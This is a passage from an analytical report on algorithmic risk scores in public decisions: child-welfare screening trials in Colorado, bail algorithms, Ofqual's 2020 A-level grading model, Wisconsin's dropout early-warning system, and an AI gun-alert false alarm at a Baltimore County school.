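Teams that could see the score chose differently among families with similar scores than teams that could not. Children screened out by teams with the score later suffered 0.06 standard deviations less harm than children screened out by teams without it. The agency investigated neither group, so the difference suggests that teams with the score were better at recognising which children were safe. Investigators also found injuries on about 11 per cent of the children referred to them by teams with the score, compared with 6 per cent of those referred by teams without it.

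Without a score, workers have to piece together a family's past from years of entries. Grimon and Mills think that by summarizing this past, the score let the team spend more of the discussion on things it leaves out, such as who has custody now or whether a parent has just stopped taking medication.

The teams' notes give some support to this idea. The share that mentioned siblings or custody rose by 4.1 percentage points from 59 per cent, and the share with words about time, such as "new" or "prior", rose by 4.3 points from 65 per cent. The benefit was also concentrated in difficult cases. Harm fell by about 0.1 standard deviations where the notes contained a question mark or a word like "unclear", and it hardly fell elsewhere.

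But the list of time words included "past" and "history", so part of that increase may be talk about the history that the score had already summarised. The trial also cannot rule out that seeing any number on the screen, even a meaningless one, would have prompted teams to think about the family's past. The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is much weaker than the evidence that harm fell.

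The paper also contains a mathematical model of how better information could help. A worker has an impression *m* of a child's risk, which equals the true risk *r* plus some random error. The worker's best estimate is a weighted average:

estimate = (1 − γ) × α + γ × *m*

Here α is the average risk among similar children, and γ is the reliability of the worker's impression, from 0 to 1. This reliability equals the variance of the true risk divided by the sum of that variance and the variance of the error. Suppose the average risk is 10 and the worker's impression of one child is 4. If γ is 0.5, the estimate is 7. If better information raises γ to 0.8, the estimate falls to 5.2, because the worker relies more on the impression and less on the average. This could explain why teams with the score investigated fewer low-scoring Black children, if they had previously judged those children partly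 by a group average. But the model assumes that the score makes workers' impressions more reliable, so it cannot show that this happened.

### Comparing assisted workers with the algorithm alone

The trial shows that workers with a score did better than workers without one. It does not directly show whether workers with a score did better than the algorithm alone, because the law did not allow the algorithm to decide cases by itself. Grimon and Mills instead estimated this comparison from the control group.

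A hypothetical algorithm would investigate the same share of children as the workers did, 30 per cent, starting with the highest scores. A rough calculation for 100 children shows how much the answer depends on assumptions. The workers investigated 30, but because their choices had little to do with the score, only about nine of those children would be among the 30 with the highest scores.

| What the workers did | What the algorithm would do | Children in 100 | How the outcome is estimated |
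|---|---|---|---|
| Investigated | Investigate | 9 | Real outcome |
| Did not investigate | Not investigate | 49 | Real outcome |
| Investigated | Not investigate | 21 | Assume the child would have been no worse off without the visit |
| Did not investigate | Investigate | 21 | Subtract an assumed benefit from the harm that occurred |

The third row assumes that the algorithm can cancel 21 investigations without harming anyone, which favours the algorithm. In the fourth row, Grimon and Mills tried a range of values for the benefit of an investigation. They assumed the benefit was the same for every child, except that it could not reduce a child's hospital visits below zero. This limit matters a lot because more than half the children in the trial had no hospital visits after the report, so an investigation could not have improved their results on this measure.

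On these assumptions, the assisted workers did slightly better than the algorithm unless an investigation reduces harm by at least one standard deviation, which would be over twice the difference between children who were removed and those who were not. But the advantage was not statistically significant, so the paper's summary overstates this when it says that people and algorithm together "would outperform" automation. A fairer conclusion is that assisted workers did at least as well as the algorithm under assumptions generous to the algorithm.

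A further comparison assumes only that the algorithm would select the highest-scoring children for investigation first. Alone, it would have selected significantly more Hispanic and low-income children than workers without scores did, while the choices of workers who had scores were more even.

### Comparing them with a mandatory threshold

Grimon and Mills also considered a stricter rule than Allegheny's default, one that would require an investigation above a certain score. To judge what it would add, they looked at children who scored 20 but whom teams had decided not to investigate, because the rule would affect them first.

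Without the score, these children went on to have almost 0.6 standard deviations more harm than the average child. Unassisted workers were missing some children in serious danger, and an automatic investigation might have found them. With the score, the children whom teams did not investigate were only about 0.1 standard deviations above average. Teams had not investigated more of the children who scored 20, but they had picked out the ones in most danger. A mandatory rule would therefore have added less, and would have sent investigators to many more homes.

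This argument assumes that later harm among children who were not investigated is a good guide to how much harm an investigation could have prevented. But a visit might not have prevented a child's serious injury, and a child with no hospital record may still badly need help. The argument also assumes that teams would assess everyone else as carefully as before, although a compulsory rule could use up investigators' time or make discussion of high scorers a formality. The difference between the two groups of children who scored 20 is uncertain (p = 0.07). The result is a reason to doubt that a mandatory threshold would have helped in this county, where workers already used the score well, but it is much weaker evidence about agencies where workers do not.

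### What workers said when the score appeared

The agency in Douglas County, also in Colorado, filmed its team meetings. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann and colleagues, 2026) analyses word-for-word transcripts of 41 of them, covering 207 reports, to study how teams react to a score, which hospital records cannot show. The county had randomly chosen some teams to see a score from 1 to 20 that predicted the same outcome as in the trial. Teams spent an average of about twelve minutes on each report.

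These teams discussed the report and reached a provisional decision before opening the score. If the score matched their decision, they moved on, and nobody in the transcripts questioned it. Scores in the middle of the range frustrated them. One team could not decide whether to investigate, and the score of 8 did not help. A worker who saw a 12 on another report called it "a very neutral number".

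When the score contradicted their judgment, workers usually explained why they thought it was wrong. They thought it gave too much weight to old history or to problems such as drinking, or left out context. Some of these explanations were sensible. In one case that scored 19, the agency had already investigated the earlier concerns. Others were guesses. Workers often expected parents' criminal records to raise the score, but the tool did not use those records. There was little sign of automation bias in these meetings. The more common risk was that workers would use a plausible story to dismiss a useful warning.

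A high score changed the final decision in only two cases. In one, a team had decided not to investigate an allegation of physical abuse, but reconsidered unexplained cuts on the child after seeing a score of 16. In the other, a team had closed a report of sexual abuse because the child already had an open case. After seeing a score of 20, the workers alerted the colleagues handling that case and proposed combining the two. Both teams responded to the score by returning to evidence they already had, as supporters of a rule against relying solely on scores would want.

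Eiermann and colleagues found no association between scores and decisions (p = 0.72). This is weak evidence because they had so few reports. Their figures are compatible with a ten-point increase in the score raising the odds of an investigation by almost 80 per cent. The score may also have had an influence even if it was not associated with decisions. In the randomised trial, decisions were also unrelated to the score, yet children had fewer injuries.

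The order of events may explain part of the difference between the two counties. Teams in the trial saw the score before their discussion, when it could still affect what they talked about, while Douglas County's teams saw it after they had made up their minds. Seeing the score later keeps the team's first judgement independent, so that judgement is better corroboration, but it leaves little discussion for the score to improve. Neither county varied the order, so this remains a guess. The recordings also date from soon after the tool was introduced, when some workers admitted they had not read the training materials, and everyone knew that researchers would be watching.

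### Morning and afternoon sessions

A much larger study, Haim and Vaithianathan's *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State* (2026), used a technical fault to estimate the effect of showing teams a score. In a county in the western United States, teams met in the morning and the afternoon, but after the tool launched in December 2021, the computer system could show scores only in the morning. Vaithianathan led the development of the tool in the Colorado trial.

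Their data contain about 130,000 records, each for one child in one report, but the main comparison uses about 22,800. Without any adjustments, teams that could see the score investigated 3.6 percentage points fewer children. After adjusting for the type of report, the supervisor and the date, the estimates depend on the tool's risk category:

| Risk category | Change in the investigation rate when the score was available |
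|---|---|
| Very low | −3.7 points |
| Low | −4.0 points |
| Medium | −2.2 points |
| High | +4.8 points |
| Very high | +1.6 points |

The estimate for the very low category is not statistically significant, but the difference between that category and the high one is. The pattern suggests that teams moved some investigations from low-risk to high-risk families, as the tool's designers would hope. Haim and Vaithianathan instead conclude that the score reduced investigations of low-risk families without increasing those of high-risk ones. Their conclusion is closer to their results for cases in which teams consulted the score. However, supervisors chose when to consult it, and may have done so more often in difficult cases.

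The paper also concludes that the score moved low-risk families from formal investigations to a gentler assessment, but its adjusted figures do not clearly support this. When the score was available, teams sent a smaller share of the lowest-risk children to the gentler assessment, by 4.9 percentage points, and a slightly larger share to a formal investigation.

A more basic problem is that the study has no measure of the gap between morning and afternoon teams before the launch. Haim and Vaithianathan describe their method as difference-in-differences, which compares how that gap changed after the launch. But they also write that unreliable time records prevented them from separating the sessions before the launch, and that this made such a comparison impossible. After the launch, morning teams investigated 48 per cent of children and afternoon teams 37 per cent. The two sessions handled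 somewhat different reports, so nobody can tell how much of that gap already existed, and the estimates are best read as suggestive.

They also found that the effects faded over time, even though teams consulted the score more often. Children just above the line between high and very high risk, where the display changed from orange to red, were more likely to be investigated than almost identical children just below it. If this second finding is right, some of the score's influence came from the colour rather than the prediction.

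### When human overrides make decisions worse

Judges who decide whether to release people before trial also choose between following an algorithm and overriding it. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023), a study of bail decisions in an American city, found that 90 per cent of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. Most of these judges' overrides were no better than random. The other 10 per cent of judges did better than the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness.

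Nobody can observe what a detained defendant would have done if released, just as nobody can observe what would have happened to a removed child who had stayed at home. Angelova and colleagues developed statistical methods to handle the missing outcomes. Their evidence suggests that the better judges made more use of relevant information the algorithm lacked and overreacted less to striking events.

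Research on other tasks also gives little reason to assume that a person using an algorithm will judge better than either would alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone's *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (2024) pooled 106 experiments and found that people using AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to beat both when the person was better than the AI, and to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. The Colorado workers did better than unassisted people, which is an easier test than beating the better of the two.

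### Why the workers did better than the judges

One likely reason is that the workers knew what the allegation was. The score left it out by design, and the workers were aware of this. A team that investigated a low-scoring child with a suspicious burn was adding information that the score lacked. A judge who overrides a bail algorithm may have less to add if the calculation already includes the charge and the criminal record. The Colorado results may also not apply to a tool that uses the caller's account, because workers would lose much of their advantage.

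Group discussion may also have helped, since a worker with a weak reason for ignoring the score had to persuade about four colleagues, whereas a judge decides alone. Grimon and Mills found some signs that the score narrowed gaps between groups of children more when teams were larger, but the county did not set team sizes at random. Discussion cannot be the whole explanation, because teams in Douglas County also had to reach agreement, and they usually agreed that the score was wrong.

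Neither the workers nor the judges get much useful feedback. A screening team rarely learns what happened in a home that nobody visited. In the trial, children reported early on benefited about as much as those reported months later, so teams showed no sign of getting better at using the score. Public scrutiny is a poor substitute for feedback. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found that judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote, but the rate of misconduct before trial hardly changed.

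The measure of success may matter most. Haim and Vaithianathan report that the score predicted removals better than workers' decisions did, and suggest that agencies consider investigating high scorers by default. But the tool's developers had trained it to predict removals, while workers were trying to decide whether a visit was justified. Grimon and Mills found a benefit from the score because they looked at injuries, and would have detected none if they had counted only removals.

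Predicting who is at most risk also differs from knowing whom a visit would help. *Budgeting Discretion* (Pokharel, Das and Fowler, 2026) describes this problem in services for homeless people, where the most vulnerable household is not always the one that would gain most from a scarce place. Similarly, a family that investigators visited last month may still score 20, but another visit may achieve little. A worker who screens out that family has overridden the prediction but has not necessarily made a mistake. Bail judges can less easily justify an override this way, because a large part of their job is to prevent misconduct before trial.

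### The rule that nobody has tested

The Colorado trial is good evidence for giving a score to workers who already have other evidence. It did not test a sole-basis rule, which requires workers who have a score to have other evidence as well. Only the score differed between the two groups of families. The same state law, which requires evidence other than the algorithm's before an investigation, applied to both groups, as did the same training against relying on the score alone.

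The comparison with the algorithm alone comes closer to testing a sole-basis rule, but it compares workers with a machine. Without the rule, an agency would usually still have the same workers using the same score. If they would have considered the allegation anyway, as the Colorado teams apparently did, the rule may change nothing. It might matter more in an agency where one tired worker handles sixty reports a day, but none of these studies took place in such an agency.

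Some evidence suggests that instructions attached to a score can change decisions. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, studied bail judges who received an explicit recommendation in some cases but not others. In borderline cases, a recommendation of leniency increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40 per cent. McKay (2025), in *Who decides?*, explains that the predictions had not changed. Albright's results are consistent with the recommendation making some decisions less risky for a judge, perhaps because a judge who followed it would be easier to defend if something went wrong.

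A sole-basis rule could work in a similar way by making a decision based on the score alone harder to defend. But the recommendations favoured a particular outcome, whereas a sole-basis rule only requires more evidence. A worker might respond by calling the child's school before deciding, or by adding a sentence to the file afterwards. To find out which, an agency would have to give two groups of workers the same score and apply the rule to only one group.

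## Grades and dropout predictions drawn from a school's past

The Colorado risk score summarised agencies' records about one family. In 2020 a model set exam grades for pupils in England, relying heavily on how earlier pupils at their school had done. Wisconsin spent about a decade predicting which of its pupils would finish high school on time, partly from facts about their schools, and meant the predictions to prompt help.

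### What English teachers supplied

In March 2020 the government cancelled that summer's exams because of the pandemic. These included GCSEs, which most pupils in England take at 16, and A levels, which they take at 18 and many university places depend on. Ministers wanted the spread of grades to be similar to other years. Ofqual's *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications*, published on A-level results day, explains how the exam regulator tried to achieve this.

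Teachers submitted a predicted grade for each pupil in each subject, meaning the grade the pupil would most likely have got in the exam. They also ranked all the pupils taking each subject at their school. Ofqual wanted the ranking because research suggests that teachers are better at judging which of two pupils is stronger than at predicting either pupil's grade.

If Ofqual had accepted all the predicted grades, the share of A-level grades at A*, the top grade, would have risen from 7.7 per cent in 2019 to 13.9 per cent, and the share at B or above from 51.1 to 65 per cent. Some schools had also predicted more generously than others, so a pupil with a cautious teacher would have lost out to an equally good pupil elsewhere.

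### How the model produced a grade

For most classes the model used the teachers' ranking and ignored their predicted grades. At A level, the exam boards took these steps:

1. They calculated what share of the school's pupils had reached each grade in the subject from 2017 to 2019.
2. They drew up a national table of how pupils with different GCSE results had gone on to do in that A level.
3. They used the table to predict results for the school's earlier pupils and for its 2020 pupils, which showed whether the new group was stronger or weaker.
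4. They adjusted the school's past results by that difference.
5. They handed out the resulting set of grades in rank order, from the top of the class to the bottom.
6. They gave each pupil a notional mark based on rank, then set national grade boundaries to keep each subject's results near a national prediction.

The adjustment in the fourth step follows a short formula:

*P* = *c* + *r* × (*q* − *p*)

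For any grade, *c* is the share of the school's earlier pupils who reached it. The national table predicts a share *p* for those earlier pupils and *q* for the 2020 pupils. The factor *r* is the lower of the two groups' shares of pupils with usable GCSE records, so a school with many missing records gets a smaller adjustment. In Ofqual's own example, 74.2 per cent of earlier pupils had reached a C or better, *p* was 62.6, *q* was 68.1 and *r* was 0.89. The prediction for 2020 was therefore 74.2 + 0.89 × (68.1 − 62.6), or 79.1 per cent, and 28 of the 35 pupils in the class got at least a C. The pupil ranked 35th got a U (ungraded), which is a fail.

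A pupil's own GCSE results counted only towards the prediction for the whole class. Outstanding results raised that prediction slightly, but did not protect the pupil from a low place in the ranking.

### One failing grade in a class of twenty

Suppose twenty pupils at a school are taking A-level biology. Over the previous three years, sixty pupils took it there and three failed. The new class has the same GCSE profile as the earlier ones, so the model makes no adjustment. It applies the past failure rate of 5 per cent to the twenty pupils and assigns the class one U, the failing grade.

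The teacher expects everybody to pass. She has to rank someone last, and chooses a girl whose practical work is slightly weaker than the next pupil's. The teacher predicts a C for her, but the girl gets a U. She would have got the same grade if she had handed in nothing all year, because her work affected the calculation only through her rank. The national grade boundaries are unlikely to change her result, because she has 50 notional marks on the model's scale and an E, the lowest pass, starts at 100.

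Even two failures among the sixty earlier pupils would have led the model to assign one failing grade, because it would have calculated two-thirds of a failing grade and rounded up.

At a school with a 5 per cent failure rate, the number of failures will vary from one class of twenty to another. If each pupil independently had a 5 per cent chance of failing, about 36 per cent of classes would have no failures and about 26 per cent would have two or more. These figures are rough, because real pupils have unequal chances. But the model would give every class exactly one U. It could be right about the school's average over many years while wrongly failing a pupil in about a third of classes.

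Ofqual tested the model by using earlier years to predict the 2019 results. With very small classes excluded, it predicted more than 90 per cent of grades to within one grade in 51 of 55 A-level subjects, and Ofqual considered its accuracy broadly similar to that of ordinary marking. This comparison favours the model, because the tests assumed that teachers would rank their pupils correctly. An error of one grade could also lose a pupil a university place that depends on an A. Good average accuracy is a poor guide to the model's accuracy for a pupil who is unlike her predecessors. According to FE Week, Ofqual's chair, Roger Taylor, said the regulator had briefed the prime minister's office on 7 August about the risks to such "outlier" pupils, among others.

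### Why small classes did better

A school's past results are a poor guide to its pupils' grades if only a few pupils have taken the subject. Ofqual therefore measured class size by the harmonic mean of the 2020 entry and the total entry in the earlier years, an average that stays close to the smaller number. If the result was under 5, pupils received their teachers' grades. If it was over 15, they received the model's grades. For results in between, the exam boards blended the two. A class of six with eighteen entries in earlier years has a harmonic mean of 9, which gave the teachers' grades 60 per cent of the weight.

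Relying on teachers' grades for small classes made statistical sense, but it favoured pupils in those classes because teachers' grades were usually higher, as Ofqual expected. Ofqual could have kept national results level by marking down larger classes, but it chose not to because their pupils would then have done worse than the statistics predicted.

The advantage was much greater in some subjects and schools than in others. In Latin, about 72 per cent of schools offering the subject had a small class, and the share of grades at A or above was 19.7 percentage points higher than the statistical prediction. In mathematics, 9 per cent of schools had a small class, and the share was 0.4 points higher than predicted. Ofqual's *Summer 2020 results analysis* (2020) shows that small classes accounted for about 8 per cent of A-level entries at independent (fee-paying) schools but 0.6 per cent at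 sixth form colleges, which teach large numbers of 16- to 18-year-olds.

| Type of school | A or above, 2019 | A or above, model's 2020 grades | A or above, final 2020 grades |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent schools | 43.3% | 48.7% | 60.4% |
| Academies | 23.1% | 25.4% | 35.9% |
| Further education colleges | 12.3% | 13.7% | 23.9% |
| Sixth form colleges | 21.9% | 22.0% | 31.5% |

Class size does not explain all of these differences, since independent schools also have more pupils close to the top grades. Ofqual found no evidence that the model was systematically biased against poorer pupils. According to Ofqual's *Annex Q*, the model lowered the predicted grades of better-off pupils more than those of poorer pupils at A and A*, but less at lower grades.

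### Results day and the withdrawal

Pupils received their A-level results on 13 August. The model had set 39.1 per cent of 718,276 grades below the teachers' predictions, most by one grade but about 25,000 by two or more, and 2.2 per cent above them. About two-thirds of A-level pupils had at least one grade lowered, according to a calculation from Ofqual's tables.

The girl in the biology class would have had few grounds for appeal. Schools had to appeal on their pupils' behalf. They could argue that an exam board had used the wrong data or that past pupils were a poor guide to that year's, for example because a boys' school had begun admitting girls. But nobody could appeal just because they disagreed with a teacher's ranking. The girl's data were correct, and the exam board had followed the procedure. Released emails reported by John Dickens in *Schools Week* (2021) show that critics had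 warned the government before results day that pupils would be judged on their schools' records "and not on individual merit".

Two days before the results, the education secretary, Gavin Williamson, promised that pupils could use their mock exam marks in an appeal. Ofqual published rules for these appeals on 15 August and withdrew them the same day. On 17 August, after protests, it decided that every pupil would receive the higher of the teacher's grade and the model's. The former prime minister Boris Johnson has since told the public inquiry into the pandemic that the algorithm did not work, the BBC reported. Williamson also gave evidence, and Tes reported that his department had not understood how unfair the model could be.

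### Whether the grades were "solely automated"

Because the GDPR restricts significant decisions made solely by computer, some lawyers asked whether pupils could use it to challenge their grades. The ICO, then Britain's data protection regulator, asked Ofqual for its view. Ofqual said in a statement published by Computer Weekly that the model involved no automated decision-making, because teachers and exam board officers helped decide the grades.

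IAPP's *A forgotten right gets into action in UK A-Level controversy* accepted that teachers had contributed to the grades but argued that an algorithm appeared to have generated them entirely. *Potential data protection challenges to A level results*, by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, asked whether pupils might have a right to make Ofqual reconsider. The grades were withdrawn before any court could decide.

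Ofqual had a reasonable argument, because no pupil in a large class could get a grade until a teacher had ranked them against the others. But teachers ranked pupils before the grades were calculated, and could not change a U they thought was absurd. Under the ICO's 2026 draft guidance, entering the data does not amount to meaningful human involvement, although a ranking is a professional judgement and not just data. Whether human involvement was meaningful might even differ between two classes in the same school, because in a tiny Latin class the teacher's own grade stood.

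The model is easier to classify by its effect on the result. It changed 41.3 per cent of the teachers' grades, and for those pupils it was a determinative basis, however many people had taken part. A rule requiring only human involvement could have allowed all of these changes.

### What happened when teachers' grades counted

After the withdrawal, 97.8 per cent of final A-level grades matched the teacher's prediction. The share at A or above rose 12.9 percentage points from 2019, compared with 2.4 points under the model. The rise was 22.1 points in music but only 9.0 in mathematics, so the value of an A depended more on the subject than before.

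Honest teachers could produce this result. Suppose each of ten pupils has a 70 per cent chance of a B and a 30 per cent chance of a C. Ofqual had asked for each pupil's most likely grade, so a careful teacher would predict ten Bs. About three of the pupils would get a C in an exam, but she can't tell which three. Almost all the teachers Ofqual interviewed said they had generally predicted how pupils would do on a good day.

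England cancelled exams again in 2021 and had teachers assess grades from pupils' work, with no statistical model to adjust them. Exam boards checked samples from some schools. Across England, Wales and Northern Ireland, 44.8 per cent of A-level grades were A or A*, up from 38.5 per cent in 2020. Teachers had better evidence about each pupil, but standards were still inconsistent between schools because each school chose most of the work and marked it.

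Ofqual had therefore identified a real problem, and any critics who thought trusting teachers would solve it were wrong. In its report, Ofqual compares the 2020 model to coursework moderation, in which exam boards check teachers' marking every year. But moderators read some of the coursework, whereas in 2020 nobody at an exam board read anything by the pupils whose grades the model lowered.

### How Wisconsin's warning system worked

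Wisconsin had one of the widest gaps in America between the graduation rates of Black and white pupils. In 2011 its education department asked for $20 million to send directly to struggling districts, but the governor cut the money from the budget. According to The Markup's *Takeaways from Our Investigation into Wisconsin's Racially Inequitable Dropout Algorithm* (2023), the department turned to prediction instead and began piloting the Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS) in 2012.

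Wisconsin's Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS) gave pupils aged about 11 to 15 a score from 0 to 100 for their chance of graduating from high school on time. According to the Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction's *WISEdash for Districts Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS) Dashboards*, it used the previous year's attendance, suspensions, test results and changes of school, along with the school attended and "a combination of student demographic attributes". The department's guide for schools did not mention that these included race, sex and eligibility for free or reduced-price school meals.

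The state set its threshold at 78.5 and allowed for a margin of error, usually about three points. A pupil with a score of 74 was high risk, because even three more points would leave the score below the threshold. A pupil with 77 was moderate risk, because the threshold fell within the margin, and one with 83 was low risk. Twice a year, staff could log on to a state website and see a red, yellow or green label beside each pupil's name.

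The department described the score as a "starting point for inquiry" that schools should combine with newer local information. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) reports that the department advised schools to look at high-risk pupils first but did not prescribe what to do for them, and that nobody systematically recorded what schools did. One superintendent told The Markup that the state had given schools the data and told them to "figure it out".

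### Did the label help anyone graduate?

The main evaluation, *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023), covers about 215,000 pupils who received predictions at about age 13 and whose graduation outcomes the state had recorded. DEWS ranked them fairly well. About 97 per cent of the low-risk pupils graduated on time, compared with 83 per cent of the moderate-risk group and just under 70 per cent of the high-risk group.

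Perdomo and colleagues tested whether a red label affected graduation by comparing pupils just on either side of the line between moderate and high risk. These pupils are almost identical apart from the label, so any jump in graduation at the line is probably due to how schools responded to it. Their sample included 1,888 pupils within one point of the line, in districts that logged on at least once a year.

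The high-risk label appeared to raise graduation rates by 4.8 percentage points, but the 95 per cent confidence interval ran from a fall of 2 points to a rise of 11.6. The Markup, working from an early version of the study, reported that DEWS had had no effect, which overstates the finding. The study could neither confirm nor exclude an increase of five points, which would be a large benefit, about the difference between a below-average Wisconsin school and a good one. The result also applies only to pupils near the cutoff for the label, and provides little evidence about those with very low scores.

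### Predicting from the school alone

Perdomo and colleagues then asked whether the state needed individual scores. They trained one model on all the available data about each pupil and another on facts about the school and district alone, such as size, spending, average test results and local income. They tested both on about 40,000 other pupils and looked at the 11 per cent whom each model rated most at risk, the same share that DEWS labelled high risk.

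Of the pupils selected by the full model, 61 per cent graduated on time, compared with 68 per cent of those selected by the school-only model. In a group of about 4,400 pupils, the full model's selection therefore included roughly 300 more who did not graduate on time. Perdomo and colleagues argue that this difference hardly matters, because if tutoring adds five percentage points to anyone's chance of graduating, it helps equally whether that chance starts at 61 or 68 per cent.

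The argument assumes that tutoring has the same effect on everyone. If it enabled one in eight of the pupils who would otherwise not graduate to do so, it would raise the graduation rate by 4.9 percentage points in the first group and 4.0 in the second, and individual scores would be worth having. But the pupils picked by the school-only model had better attendance and test results, so they may have been easier to help. Nobody recorded what help the pupils got, so it is not known which is true.

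Another reason Perdomo and colleagues give for directing help to schools is that five of Wisconsin's more than 500 high schools accounted for a tenth of all the pupils who left without a diploma. A state can give those schools smaller classes or more counsellors without labelling any child. This approach would miss struggling pupils in successful schools. The researchers also warn that their finding depends on how segregated Wisconsin's districts are, and may not hold in a place like New York City.

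The same kind of inference from a school to its pupils led to the failing grade for the girl in the biology class. It does far less harm here because the state would be acting on the school. An extra counsellor is useful even if most pupils would have graduated anyway, whereas a failing grade is given to a particular pupil.

### False alarms and race

The Markup reported that DEWS was wrong nearly three-quarters of the time when it predicted that a pupil would not graduate on time, and wrong significantly more often about Black and Hispanic pupils than about white ones. But a red label meant only that a pupil's predicted chance of graduating on time was below about 75 per cent, so many pupils with one were more likely than not to graduate. As a group, pupils with red labels failed to graduate on time about three times as often as Wisconsin pupils in general. Still, a teacher who took red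 to mean "will drop out" would usually be wrong, and The Markup found that staff had little training in what the labels meant.

The finding about race seems to conflict with the study, which found the scores more accurate for non-white pupils. Among pupils whose actual graduation rate was 80 per cent, white pupils had scores of about 35 and non-white pupils about 60. A school that helped pupils with the lowest scores first would therefore have helped white pupils before equally at-risk pupils of other races.

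Both findings can be true because "false alarm" has two meanings. The graduation rates below are close to Wisconsin's in 2019–20, and the other numbers are invented.

| Group | Pupils | Labelled high risk | Labelled but graduate | All who graduate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 1,000 | 50 | 40 | 940 |
| Black | 1,000 | 400 | 260 | 750 |

In this example, the high-risk label is wrong for 80 per cent of the white pupils who receive it and 65 per cent of the Black pupils, so it is more reliable for Black pupils. But among pupils who go on to graduate, 35 per cent of Black pupils had been labelled high risk, compared with 4 per cent of white pupils.

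The department's spokesperson, Abigail Swetz, told The Markup that the analysis was not racist but "math that reflects our systems", and that the state needed such tools because the education system itself was racist. After seeing more of the findings, Swetz said that the reporters misunderstood how DEWS worked, but did not explain what they had misunderstood. The department also told PBS Wisconsin that DEWS was meant to direct support to pupils who might need it.

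That defence depends on how well the support works. American public bodies that use race to treat people differently must show that doing so is narrowly tailored to a compelling purpose. Lawyers quoted in *Dropout Risk System Under Scrutiny After The Markup Report* (García Mathewson, 2023) doubted that DEWS could meet this test if it did not raise graduation rates. Two Black pupils near Milwaukee, Mia Townsend and Maurice Newton, did not know the system existed until a reporter contacted them. In *We're Not Living a Predicted Life* (Townsend, 2023), Newton objects that the words "high risk" discourage struggling pupils.

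The department paused DEWS on 12 October 2023, along with a similar system for college and career readiness, and told districts to rely on local data. In August 2026 it was still evaluating the future of both.

### Evidence for help and evidence for a grade

If a red label leads only to a conversation with a counsellor, the school needs no further proof that the pupil is at risk, but it does need evidence about what would help. Two pupils may both score 70, one because he misses school to look after a younger brother and the other because she cannot follow the mathematics. A maths tutor would not help him. The counsellor can learn the reasons from current attendance, a teacher and the pupils themselves. Teachers also need a way to refer pupils who are labelled green or have no label, who will otherwise be overlooked.

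A dropout-risk label needs much stronger support when a school uses it for another purpose. Middle schools in the city of Racine once used Wisconsin's Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS) to choose pupils for a "Violence Free Zone" programme, which included sending disruptive pupils to a separate classroom. Schools should base such decisions on what a pupil did rather than on a low predicted chance of graduating.

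A grade records what a pupil has achieved, so the evidence for it has to include that pupil's own work. According to FE Week, Ofqual first suggested in March 2020 that exams be held with pupils spaced apart, and then suggested delaying them. Either option would have produced such evidence. A submission to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2026) mentions another approach that would have done so, which was to assess grades from pupils' work instead of moderating them by algorithm.

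A school's past results could still show an exam board which grades to check. In the biology class, past results implied one failure and the teacher predicted none, so the board would have reason to ask for the work of the three lowest-ranked pupils. An examiner from another school could grade it without seeing the school's results or the teacher's predictions. The girl would get a C if her work merited one. If all three pupils' work was weaker than the teacher had claimed, the board would have grounds to check the rest of the class.

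Doing this for every A-level class in England would have meant collecting work from up to about 158,000 entries, since there were 52,736 combinations of school and subject. Including only classes where the teacher's judgement differed sharply from the record would have reduced that number. Collecting the work would still have been difficult in 2020, because schools had closed to most pupils in March and some had far more finished work on file than others.

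## Weapon and threat alerts in schools

A principal who receives a computer alert about a gun may have only minutes to act, whereas England's exam regulator had about five months to decide how to award grades without exams. Waiting for better evidence about a gun could lead to deaths. American schools buy two main kinds of alert software. One searches camera footage for weapons, and the other searches pupils' messages and files for threats or signs of distress.

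### Nineteen minutes at Kenwood High School

Schools in Baltimore County, Maryland, have used a gun detection system called Omnilert since 2023. It searches footage from existing security cameras and sends an alert when it finds an object that resembles a firearm. According to Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025), trained safety staff then look at the image and validate or cancel the alert, and they notify the police if they validate it. Principals and some other staff also receive the alerts and cancellations, but only "for awareness purposes".

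On 20 October 2025, four football players were sitting outside Kenwood High School after practice, eating Doritos and waiting for a lift home. The district's update gives these times:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | Omnilert sends an alert |
| 7:05–7:06 p.m. | The district's head of school safety, a safety manager and a school safety official from the county police review the alert and cancel it |
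| 7:17 p.m. | The principal reports the alert to the school's police officer, who calls the local precinct because school hours are over |
| 7:23 p.m. | The first officer arrives, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon |

*School's AI Surveillance System Flagged Student's Bag of Doritos as a Gun* (Simpson, 2026) summarises the complaint that Taki Allen and three friends later filed in court. In their account, eight officers ran towards them, several with guns drawn. The officers handcuffed and searched Allen, who was 16, and his friends at the same time, and found no weapon. Safety staff had cancelled the alert 11 minutes before the principal's call and 17 minutes before the first officer arrived.

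### What the Inspector General found

Maryland's Inspector General for Education investigated after complaints about the system and reported in November 2025. According to The Banner, the principal had opened the alert from a text message, followed a link to the video and paused it to enlarge the image. The investigators found that someone zooming in on a phone this way could miss the text cancelling the alert. The principal described trying to contact safety staff, and noticed the cancellation only after police said they had cleared the school grounds.

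Fifteen people had received the alert, ten of them in the police department. The district told the investigators that it had trained administrators in person before switching the system on, but it provided no attendance records.

Staff had received thousands of alerts since 2023, and fewer than 1 per cent had required a call to the police. Omnilert accepts many false alarms by design. In a statement quoted in WCBM's *Students sue Baltimore Co. schools and AI company* (2026), the company said it sends anything that could be a firearm to people for review because it considers missing a real gun the worst outcome. An alert therefore means only that someone should look, and a principal who called the police about every alert would almost always do so unnecessarily.

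The Inspector General found no racial bias, reasoning that the software analyses moving objects and does not consider race or sex. This is weak evidence, because a system can make more mistakes about one group without using race as an input, for example if it was trained mostly on images of light-skinned hands. A better test would compare how often the system wrongly flags pupils of each race. Allen is Black, and his grandfather, Lamont Davis, also asked whether the principal would have called the police about white pupils, which a test of the software could not answer.

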